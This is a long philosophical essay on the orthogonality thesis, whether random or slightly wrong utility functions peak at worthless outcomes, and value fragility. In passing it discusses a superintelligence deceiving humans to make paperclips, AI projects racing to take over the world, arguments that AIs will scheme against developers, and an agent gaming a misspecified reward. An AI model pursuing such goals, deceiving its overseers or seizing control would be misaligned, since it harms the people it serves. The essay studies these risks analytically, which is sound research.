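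Theorists have also written exact formulas for agents with unlimited computing power. Armstrong claimed that one could plug any utility function into AIXI, the idealised agent behind AIXI-tl. A reader pointed out that standard AIXI maximises only a sensory reward. Arbital's writers rely on work on "tiling agents", which reason about rewriting themselves and keep their goals when they do. These formulas do not restrict the choice of utility function. As of early 2017, the most advanced of them needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. For a statement of size 10, that could mean 2 to the power of 1,024 steps.

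Anyone who thinks that all AIs will end up kind must therefore hold that engineers could shrink these formulas to a practical size for kind goals but not for paperclips. According to the Arbital entry, there is no known reason to expect this. Christiano, commenting on the entry, called the formulas the only robust argument for the thesis, but added that they don't cover efficiency. He thought 99 per cent confidence in the thesis far too high. His doubts offer little comfort, though, because he thought human values much more likely than paperclip-making to be a goal that a superintelligence couldn't hold. For instance, perhaps only goals about an agent's own sensory data can remain stable in a powerful system.

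Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is a goal that no designers could give to an efficient machine, even if a whole society worked on it for a million years, and that no training or evolution could produce. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and does so accurately. A human-level machine with the goal of making paperclips could ask the oracle what each plan would lead to, then choose the plan that would produce the most. Together they would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so a denier must also claim that nobody could build the oracle or use it this way.

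He separates two ways in which the thesis could fail. Under incompleteness, there are some goals that no superintelligence we build could have. Under convergence, all superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the thesis but might still leave many worthless goals available. To remove the worry about worthless futures, an objector must show that superintelligences would converge on good goals.

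### Moral facts and the motive to act on them

One route to convergence goes through ethics. Dung attributes it to Olle Häggström, who set out the argument in 2018:

1. There are objective moral facts (moral realism).
2. These facts are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

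Both views have substantial support. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the true share lower.

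Moral realism alone does not imply that a superintelligence would come to hold good goals. A mind could know every moral fact and be unmoved, as a tone-deaf scholar can know which symphonies are great and never want to hear one. The argument also needs internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate those who make them. But many internalists claim this only of people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

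Dung then grants the strongest version of internalism and argues that it still does not help. He considers an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist accepts that such people exist but says they aren't making genuine moral judgements, because they use "ought" without the motive that belongs to its meaning. She would say the same of a superintelligence that announced "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism would tell us how to describe the machine, but it would not prevent the killing.

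An objector could claim that any mind that understands the moral facts will be motivated by them. Bostrom describes several ways a dangerous machine could exist even if this were true. It might have other desires strong enough to override the moral motive. It might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp the moral facts fully. Or it might be built so strangely that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires. To exclude all these cases, the objector must say that a mind without moral motivation would be worse at something practical, such as predicting people or building spacecraft. Arbital reports no known case of someone who had studied the arguments closely and still held this view.

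The comparison with mathematics gives the objection some support. Numbers aren't physical objects, yet any superintelligence would discover truths about them, so perhaps it would discover truths about goodness too. But arithmetic is useful for any goal, including making paperclips. A paperclip maximizer would also find it useful to know what humans consider good, since that would help it predict and deceive them. This knowledge would not necessarily lead it to do what they consider good.

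The philosopher Peter Railton presents a more practical version of the objection. As Dung reports it, Railton cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, so it would be hard to remove one ability without damaging the other. Dung replies that an ability to reason about morality is not a motive to be moral. This reply works well against Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals at least as well as we can. It is less convincing against Railton, because responding to someone's suffering may already include being moved by it. If Railton is right, a superintelligence unmoved by suffering is possible but hard to build.

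Dung answers with evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much of some reward as it can. Programs have become excellent at collecting rewards for pointless behavior, such as moving in circles indefinitely. He admits that nobody knows whether an equally wide range of rewards could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

### Would a mind that had to work out its own goal become ethical?

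The reply that a paperclip maximizer has no motive to change assumes that it already has a definite goal. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that it would. "Maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Nor does it specify whether a clip still counts if all the paper, and everyone who might use it, has been turned into more clips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

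It is puzzling how a machine could learn its final goal, because learning needs a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard looks like its real final goal. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes coherence as the solution. The machine adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, treating none of them as beyond revision, much as a person works out what she really wants from life.

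He argues that coherence leads to ethics by way of personal identity, because coherent plans require the cooperation of one's future selves. His example, taken from Sharon Street, is Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to hospital, and she hardly seems to be one agent.

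Software can be copied, split and merged, so a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its projects. Looking back, it would also see no sharp line between itself and the designers who gave it its task, or between those designers and other people. It would therefore try to make its goals cohere with everyone's, which Petersen thinks comes very close to ethical reasoning. If its task were to make paperclips, it would make useful ones and leave people alive to use them.

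The step from designers to everyone seems the weakest. A machine can understand where its goals came from without adopting the aims of whoever supplied them. People know that their desires evolved because they promoted reproduction, yet many use contraception. Coherence also depends on what one is trying to fit together. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering, and a mind like his could take everyone's wishes into account in order to frustrate them. Petersen's machine becomes ethical because it considers adopting other people's goals as its own, and that is already a large part of being ethical.

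Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument depends on many plausible claims all being true. Five independent claims, each with a 79 per cent chance of being true, would give roughly that figure. He also concedes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and permitted size, and this simple goal were enough to produce real superintelligence.

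### New science and old goals

Learning might also unsettle a definite goal. A goal refers to things in the world, and science keeps changing our account of what the world contains. An agent that wanted to maximise phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning materials gave off, would have to decide what to want once it learned that phlogiston does not exist. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis.

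William Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that humans get through ontological crises, in which a discovery upsets their picture of the world, because their values are loose. A person's priorities differ slightly between morning and evening, and people also absorb bits of the other points of view they imagine. Some of these versions of a person cope with the discovery better than others, so the person emerges with somewhat different values. If minds can get through such crises only in this way, any mind capable of pioneering science must let its values drift. A machine rigid enough to keep pursuing paperclips would be too rigid to understand us or exploit new physics, and Gillis expects that we could anticipate the threat and destroy it.

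The argument depends heavily on whether a new understanding of physics would leave a goal undefined. People learned that solid objects are mostly empty space and went on wanting tables, because they could still identify tables under the new physics. The goal of making paperclips should survive in the same way. Someone the alien was paying to make paperclips would not give up a galaxy because quantum mechanics had complicated the idea of a wire.

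Gillis also admits that his conclusion may be little comfort, since the machine might drift to a weirdly alien goal before it "eats the universe". Drift helps only if it tends towards something good. He wonders whether values have attractors, goals that many different minds would drift towards, and suggests keeping as many options open as possible.

### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, develops that suggestion. The post, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. But it predicts that competition among self-improving agents would favor the survival of those whose goals lead directly to more intelligence, better models of the world and more options.

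The writer expects a paperclip maximizer to be at a disadvantage in a long contest with rivals that want power and understanding for their own sake. Unlike them, it has to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of its latest physics and turn down changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable.

Defenders of orthogonality reply that a paperclip maximizer would do science and gather resources as a means to making paperclips. The writer answers that this explains how it would behave for a while, but leaves open whether its motives would survive repeated upheavals. That is a fair distinction, but it also matters how large a disadvantage such a goal would be. Christiano worked through a toy example in which two projects race to take over the world and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per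 cent of the time. He added that the handicap would matter more in a longer race, where luck averages out, or in one with more competitors.

Selection may not favour intelligence for its own sake, either. One commenter on the post pointed to ants, which are very successful without much intelligence. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful parts from one another, vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete very clever ones. The writer replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

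Selection acts on a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of successors, but a paperclip maximizer that had become a singleton would have no outside rivals with more adaptable motives to overtake it. The post's writer calls this the real crux and answers that a singleton would still need to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it cannot fully model.

These tasks do require intelligence, but a paperclip maximizer would have reason to stay intelligent, since failing at them would mean fewer paperclips. That doesn't imply it would be replaced by a system that values intelligence for its own sake. Selection could return if the singleton's own parts or copies began to compete. Christiano also raised this possibility, imagining internal processes that spread because they are good at spreading, and that the larger mind must work to suppress. The risk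 to a singleton depends on how well it could check its copies, which nobody knows. Selection before the takeover seems more important, and at that stage a system with a thin goal needs to win only once.

Even if the writer were right, the resulting minds would pursue more intelligence but might not be kind. The writer thinks richer thought and understanding could have value without humans. This defence differs from the claim that superintelligences converge on good goals, and whether it succeeds depends on what the minds would be like.

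### A trivial thesis and an ambitious one

Geraschenko objects mainly to how people use the orthogonality thesis. He calls the form its supporters defend "true-but-useless" and the form they need "useful-but-implausible". He asks whether arbitrarily powerful agents could have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Supporters told him that such preferences do not count as goals, and he suspects that a better understanding of intelligence would exclude more candidates. He expects the thesis to be false if "any goal" means any goal that present knowledge does not exclude, but it is trivially true if the phrase means any goal that a powerful agent can have.

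Yudkowsky replied that excluding circular preferences doesn't affect the arguments that rely on the thesis, since a friendly agent and a paperclip maximizer would both remain possible. His reply is enough for the possibility claim, but it doesn't answer Geraschenko's wider worry, because the typicality, near-miss and forecast claims all depend on information that the thesis doesn't contain. Someone who accepts the thesis because a paperclip maximizer could exist, and then expects the first superintelligence to resemble one, has switched from the possibility claim to a forecast, as Geraschenko describes.

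Others have noticed the same slide between claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the claim that clever minds with bad goals are possible with the much bolder claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* accepted the thesis in principle but called its "practical version" obviously false, because humans would find some combinations of intelligence and goals much easier to build than others. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

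A modest use of the thesis avoids this complaint. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it to argue that training a very capable system does not guarantee that the system will care about human welfare or the objective moral good. This removes one reason for confidence without predicting what goals the system will have instead. Armstrong likewise expected the thesis to narrow as people learned how they would build such machines. He wrote that by the eve of the first superintelligence, the most likely outcome would be a machine with particular goals, either those its designers wanted or those produced by specific errors.

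## Why a randomly drawn utility function is expected to peak at worthless states

The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to have a goal like maximizing paperclips, but it doesn't imply that such goals are common or rare. The typicality claim is that nearly all randomly drawn goals are of this kind. Because there are infinitely many possible goals, "nearly all" has no meaning until someone specifies a probability distribution over them.

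### What "random" means here

Arbital draws utility functions, written as computer programs, in a way that makes shorter programs more likely. The Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function *U*, written K(*U*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) explains that this length is relative to one fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. One draws a random *U* with a weight of 2^(-K(*U*)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

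Arbital offers this formula as a starting point and suggests some repairs. Some programs never halt, so they never return a score. Very short programs get most of the probability, and many of them hardly describe goals. For example, a program that scores every outcome 0 is about as short as a program can be, but an agent with that utility function would have no reason to do anything. One can also require that an agent could feasibly pursue *U*, as the orthogonality thesis does.

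Drawing a utility function at random is different from copying the goal of a random agent that exists. If most such agents evolved in groups, many might care about their young or enjoy company, and the outcomes they most prefer could be far better than a universe full of paperclips.

A random utility function in this sense is a short program, so it has to score outcomes by some regularity, such as how many objects of a certain shape they contain. It does not give every distinguishable outcome its own random score between 0 and 1. If 300 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe an outcome, there are about 2 × 10^90 outcomes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If each had its own random score, we couldn't infer the score of one from the score of any other, and we couldn't pursue such a goal.

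### Why good goals might need long programs

Arbital uses "complexity of value" for both the typicality claim and a claim about programming. *Complexity of value* says that anyone who wrote out an AI's goal completely, so that it needed to learn nothing more from humans, would have to include a great deal of information to get an acceptable result. If that is right, good goals have long programs, which the measure gives very little weight.

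The entry begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. Anything valued for itself has to be listed separately, even if it is also a means to another item on the list. Freedom, for instance, tends to make people happier, so a weak AI that maximised happiness might give people more freedom. A powerful one would find something more effective, such as a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would disappear.

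Arbital also has an imagined dialogue in which a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI suggests a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. The programmer objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. The AI couldn't have worked out any of the programmer's answers from the earlier ones, so each answer makes the specification longer.

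Factual reasoning seems to be different. Human brains evolved to find fruit and notice plots, and the same brains later discovered general relativity, perhaps because good factual reasoning has a simple core: prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Arbital's writers think goodness has no such core. They admit that they have no general proof, and rely partly on the fact that hardly any strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990, because there are so many fewer short strings than long ones. (They put the share at fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is much too cautious. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the share is below 1 in 10^23.)

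The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to typical strings, and a description of human values was not chosen at random. The first 1,000 bytes of pi look patternless, yet a short program can print them. Failed attempts to compress human values are better evidence that they are hard to compress. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all human value to pleasure, and Jürgen Schmidhuber to better compression of sensory information. Most people can quickly name something that each proposal leaves out, although a hedonist will say that Bentham left out nothing.

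LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a random AI is very unlikely to maximise them. The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but it is weaker than the claim that a random utility function typically peaks at worthless states. A utility function could differ from human values and still have a highly valuable optimum, for instance by counting only the symphonies that contented aliens compose for one another. The stronger claim depends on the length of the shortest program that specifies a utility function with a good optimum, and that program may be much shorter than a full description of what humans care about.

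### The effect of extra bits

Suppose the shortest program with a good optimum is *b* bits longer than the shortest program with a worthless optimum. The good one then has 2^(-*b*) times the weight of the worthless one.

| Extra bits (*b*) | Relative weight of the good program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | About 1 in 10^30 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 10^301 |

A thousand bits is not much. It is the space that 125 characters of plain text take up on a computer.

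The probability of a good optimum depends on the total weight of all good programs and all worthless ones, but the table compares only one of each. Many utility functions can share an optimum, since changing how a function ranks mediocre outcomes doesn't change its best outcome. If *b* is 10, about a thousand good functions of that length would together match the weight of the single worthless one at 200 bits. But longer programs also allow more worthless goals, such as making staples, clips of a particular alloy, or spheres of a particular width. Nobody can calculate the totals exactly, because no general method exists for computing K.

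The choice of universal machine matters too. On a machine with a one-symbol instruction for "flourishing civilisation", a good goal would be very short. Switching machines can change any function's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that could be hundreds of bits or more. A 10-bit difference in complexity between two goals therefore shows very little, and only a large difference would remain after a change of machine.

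A more serious difficulty is that a short program could point to minds that already contain the information. Arbital considers a simple machine, with perhaps 100 internal states, that finds value by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to find one similar to humanity. Arbital excludes this machine because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mistreat the minds it simulated. Limiting the random draw to feasible goals would also exclude it.

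In a universe that already contains people, a shorter program could specify value indirectly, by scoring each outcome on how well it matches what those people would want on reflection. Arbital's claim about programming excludes such indirect goals, which the entry calls "meta" solutions, but the typicality claim has to count them because they are also programs and have some chance of being drawn.

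A program of this kind would have to distinguish people from everything else in the universe and then work out what they want. Methods that infer goals from behaviour usually assume that people act roughly optimally, but people make systematic mistakes. A man who keeps losing at chess might be a poor player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. The pointer therefore needs extra bits to describe how people make mistakes, while a paperclip goal does not need them. The pointer could still be far shorter than a list of everything good, so a good optimum may need fewer bits than Frankena's list suggests.

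The gap may also be small if pleasure is the only good, since a universe of tiny happy brains would then be an excellent outcome with a fairly short description. But the program would still have to specify what pleasure is. If that took 20 bits more than specifying the shape of a paperclip, the goal of maximizing pleasure would have about a millionth of the weight of the goal of maximizing paperclips. A hedonist can therefore deny that value is complex and still expect most random goals to peak at states without pleasure.

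### Why optima tend to repeat

Program length bears on which goals are common, while a separate argument concerns what their optima look like. The Arbital paperclip maximizer's score adds up over copies, so a second identical clip adds as much as the first. In another example with invented numbers, an agent with this kind of score has 1,000 units of energy and three designs to choose from.

| Design | Score per object | Energy per object | Total score if it uses all the energy |
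|---|---|---|---|
| Large ornate clip | 10 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Plain clip | 3 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Plain clip containing a happy mind | 3 | 4 | 750 |

The plain clip has the best score per unit of energy, so the agent makes nothing else. Splitting the energy equally between plain and ornate clips would give a total of 2,500. No mixture can beat the best single design, because a mixture's total is a weighted average of the totals in the last column. Even if one design were better by only a tenth of a per cent, the agent would make only that design. If both energy and iron were scarce, the best plan might need two designs, but not thousands.

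The happy mind disappears because it uses energy and adds nothing to the score. Any other valuable feature that uses resources and that the utility function doesn't include would disappear too, unless it helped the agent make more clips.

The agent has to find the best design before it can repeat it. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, a paper on the psychology of boredom, describes a choice that any adaptive organism faces between exploitation (taking actions with known benefits) and exploration (trying new actions in case they turn out better). Exploration would keep a paperclip maximizer's universe varied for a while. Yudkowsky (*In Praise of Boredom*, 2009) expects the maximizer to begin by putting a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make clips, while using the best method found so far "over and over and over again". As research brought smaller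 improvements, the maximizer would do less of it and make more clips.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a million units of energy left and a research project would use 1,000. The project is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise efficiency by more than about 0.1 per cent. If physical laws limit how efficiently anyone can make a clip, the possible improvements must eventually become too small to justify the energy needed to find them, and from then on every clip has the same design.

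Any intelligent agent might need something like boredom while it searches, because efficient searchers avoid looking in the same place twice. The psychology paper gives this some support by proposing that boredom is an adaptive signal for managing the choice between exploring and exploiting. But a signal useful only for searching has no use once the search is over. Yudkowsky thinks humans also want novelty for its own sake, and that a paperclip maximizer would not.

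The argument for repetition fails when each additional copy of an object does not add the same amount to an agent's score. Suppose the score is the square root of the number of spheres plus the square root of the number of cubes, and each object takes one unit of energy to make. With 100 units, making only spheres gives a score of 10, while making fifty of each gives about 14. An agent will make many kinds of thing if additional copies of each kind add less and less to its score, or if its score depends directly on variety.

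But the variety might be trivial. Yudkowsky points out that a video-game level with slightly different pixel colours each time is still the same level. An agent with a crude rule about variety could satisfy it by stamping a different serial number on every paperclip. Soares's puppet shows are worthless even though no two speeches are alike, so an optimum can be bad without being repetitive.

A utility function can also level off. If an agent gains no utility from paperclips beyond the first million, every world with at least a million paperclips is an optimum, including worlds full of flourishing civilisations. The utility function then doesn't determine whether the outcome is good. The agent might still use the remaining matter to make sure that it had its million.

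Nobody has shown what share of random utility functions are additive. The share may be large, because "count the objects of this kind" is an easy program to write. But without an estimate, the repetition argument does not show that a typical utility function peaks at worthless states.

### How far the verdict depends on the measure

Anyone who talks about "most" goals has chosen a measure, and different measures can give different answers. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 essay, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick the chord. It is one third if you choose the two endpoints at random, one half if you choose a random point along a random radius and draw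 the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a very different measure from Arbital's. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney takes a finite list of outcomes and treats any assignment of scores as exactly as likely as the same scores shuffled among the outcomes. He uses this measure to study power, but it also implies that, apart from ties, every attainable outcome is equally likely to be the optimum. The chance of a worthless optimum is therefore the share of attainable outcomes that are worthless.

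The share of outcomes that are worthless depends on how one lists the outcomes. If each exact arrangement of atoms is a separate outcome, worthless arrangements vastly outnumber the rest, and the typicality claim is true. If the list has only two entries, "the future is wonderful" and "the future is not wonderful", the chance of each is one half. Arbital's measure avoids this problem by drawing programs instead of outcomes, but it depends on the choice of programming language.

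In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope attacked a related argument, that AIs will probably scheme against their developers because a schemer could have any of a huge variety of goals. They parodied it with the case of a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gets most of the others wrong. Someone who counted these functions equally would expect the network to fail on new sums, yet networks trained on this problem learn to do them.

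Some commenters replied that Belrose and Pope had used the wrong measure. Far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a count that takes this into account does not predict failure. One commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free to vary and so corresponds to many longer strings. Arbital's measure already gives simple functions more weight, so the parody doesn't refute the typicality claim.

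Belrose and Pope's objection to the notion of simplicity itself is harder to answer. If "simple" means short in a language that gives short codes to likely things, then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. If it means having a short program on a universal machine, someone has to explain why program length on that machine is relevant to real AIs. They remark that neural networks look nothing like the idealised reasoner that theorists build from a prior based on program length.

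Defenders of counting arguments answer that the exact probability measure over goals hardly matters. A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* imagined drawing an idealised agent's goal at random, with probabilities set by program length, and offered odds of 999,999 to 1 that the agent would not want to build anime cat-girls. That goal would be likely only if the measure were designed to favour it, and the commenter thinks the same is true of friendliness. The essay's writer replied that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments" and would need a measure over measures.

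The reply is correct, but it doesn't supply a plausible measure on which good optima are common. They are common on the two-entry list because "wonderful" is written into it. Until someone finds a better example, it seems reasonable to accept the typicality claim for measures that contain no information about what is good, with some doubt about short programs that point to people.

Real agents are not drawn from such probability measures. The essay gives the example of legs. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs without much difficulty. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to creationist arguments that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen by chance, though evolution did not find them by drawing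 at random.

Some real agents may not have a utility function to draw. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that neither humans nor language models have a single one. A language model picks with some randomness among plausible continuations of the conversation, rather than scoring every possible answer and choosing the best.

The typicality claim can still indicate how much information a good goal needs. If the gap is 1,000 bits, the process that produces the first superintelligence has to supply roughly that much information about what makes a world good. Human writing contains far more than that on the subject, but a system could know all of it without caring about it.

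## What happens when a utility function is almost right

Developers who aim at a good goal may miss by only a little, so a superintelligence could end up with values much closer to ours than values drawn at random. The near-miss claim is that maximizing some of these values would still produce a worthless outcome.

### Three minds with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines three minds. Each has nearly everything that humans value, with one omission.

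A superintelligence whose utility function is almost right but lacks a dislike of repetition would find a single, highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time, as far out into space as it could reach.

Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy most, but doesn't care whether they correspond to real events. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, though none of this has happened. Yudkowsky thinks the future would be good if this mind pursued the events as well as the feelings.

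The remaining mind makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still somewhat confuses him.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is more than one value whose loss alone would leave the future worth nothing. He does not say this of every value. In a list of twenty, perhaps three are indispensable and we would merely miss the others. Elsewhere, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, he goes further. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes and someone began to alter it, he expects the value of the resulting future to fall rapidly. The three minds don't support that broader claim, because each lacks a whole value rather than having a slightly distorted version of one.

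A hedonist would agree with Yudkowsky only about the mind that places no value on experience, since the endless replay and the imaginary love affair both feel wonderful.

Yudkowsky also thinks that nothing would repair the omission, because once a superintelligence without the missing value controls everything, nobody with any power would want to restore it. In a human society, somebody who still cared about the value could complain.

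### Why similar values might lead to very different places

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that readers of Yudkowsky easily come away with the general lesson that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead somewhere worthless or horrible. Value fragility is this claim applied to any two agents, A and B. If their values differ slightly even after both have reflected on them, a future optimised very hard for A's values will probably be quite low in value by B's.

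This is separate from the question of whether A and B would agree after longer reflection. They might start far apart and end with identical values, in which case fragility would not matter, but if they ended only almost in agreement, they might still want very different galaxies.

The usual reason for expecting fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a school judges essays by their length. Among the essays pupils would have written anyway, longer ones may well be better, because pupils who know more have more to write. But the longest essay a machine could produce might be one word repeated a billion times. Researchers use the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases like this, where two measures rank ordinary cases similarly but extreme ones differently.

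Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. They agree partly because they built their theories to fit cases like these. Alexander suggests that, at the extremes, utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us spend all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

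Carlsmith then puts the argument more formally. Within a limited range of outcomes, the true utility function and the slightly wrong one may be well correlated. An extreme optimiser searches a much larger range, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, learning that a world has the highest possible wrong score tells us nothing about its true value, and our best guess is the average value of a random arrangement of matter. For most people that is close to nothing. (Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might be content with it.)

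Carlsmith concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, and that its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. This is a large gap, because a correlation can weaken at the extremes without vanishing, in which case the optimum of the wrong function could still be fairly good.

### Dividing 90 units among three goods

A small example shows both possibilities. A superintelligence has 90 units of resources to divide among happiness, knowledge and friendship, in amounts x1, x2 and x3. The true value of a division is V = (x1·x2·x3)^(1/3), the cube root of their product. If any amount is 0, V is 0. The best division is 30 units each, which gives V = 30.

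Suppose the superintelligence maximises x1 + x2 + 1.01·x3, so it values friendship 1 per cent too highly. An equal division of the 90 units scores 90.3 by this rule, while putting them all into friendship scores 90.9, about two thirds of 1 per cent more. The superintelligence therefore puts them all into friendship, and the actual value, V, falls to 0.

Now suppose it maximises √x1 + √x2 + 2√x3. The error is much bigger, because friendship gets double weight. But the square roots bring diminishing returns, so the maximum includes some of everything, as in the earlier case of the spheres and cubes. The division that maximises this sum is 15, 15 and 60, which makes V about 23.8, or 79 per cent of its maximum. If friendship's weight were 1 per cent too high instead of doubled, the loss would be less than a hundredth of 1 per cent.

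If happiness drops out of the rule altogether, leaving √x2 + 2√x3, the superintelligence chooses 0, 18 and 72, and V is 0 again.

Omission and linearity cause the loss of value here, and error alone need not. But if the score is linear, meaning that every extra unit of a good adds the same amount, almost any error, however small, puts the maximum at a state of low value.

The results also depend on V, which treats every good as necessary. True value may not be like that. If it were (√x1 + √x2 + √x3)²/9 instead, the best division would still be 30 each, worth 30, but plenty of one good could partly make up for the lack of another.

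| What the superintelligence maximises | Its division | Value if every good is necessary | Value if goods can partly replace one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + 1.01·x3 | 0, 0, 90 | 0 | 10 |
| √x1 + √x2 + 2√x3 | 15, 15, 60 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| √x2 + 2√x3 | 0, 18, 72 | 0 | 18 |

Under the more forgiving measure, omitting happiness loses 40 per cent of the value, so the result is bad but far from worthless. If true value were simply the average of the three amounts, all three divisions would be worth 30 and none of the errors would matter. Yudkowsky's conclusion about his three minds therefore assumes that no amount of anything else can make up for a lack of novelty, contact with reality or experience. That is quite plausible for experience but much more doubtful for novelty.

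A goal can also go wrong by including something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward, M, each time it reaches its real goal, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The designers mistakenly add a reward of M/20 for each step the agent spends at a stepping stone on the way. If M is 1,000 and the agent can reach the real goal once every 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of about 1 per step, while waiting at the stepping stone earns 50, so the agent waits there forever. This score is linear too, since the thousandth step at the stepping stone earns as much as the first.

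### A theorem about goods that a goal omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about utility functions that omit something a person values. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. A constraint, such as limited resources, forces trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot then changes the world in small steps, raising the proxy towards its highest achievable value.

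If the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would still be changing the world.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this need not be a bad result. Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, and diversity and well-being can't go below 0. The system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The total is 14.1, or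 71 per cent of the maximum.

The main theorem gives conditions for a much worse outcome, in which optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility down to a chosen level, however low, or below it. The theorem assumes that, for every such level, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. It also assumes that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise, but it is not guaranteed without compactness.

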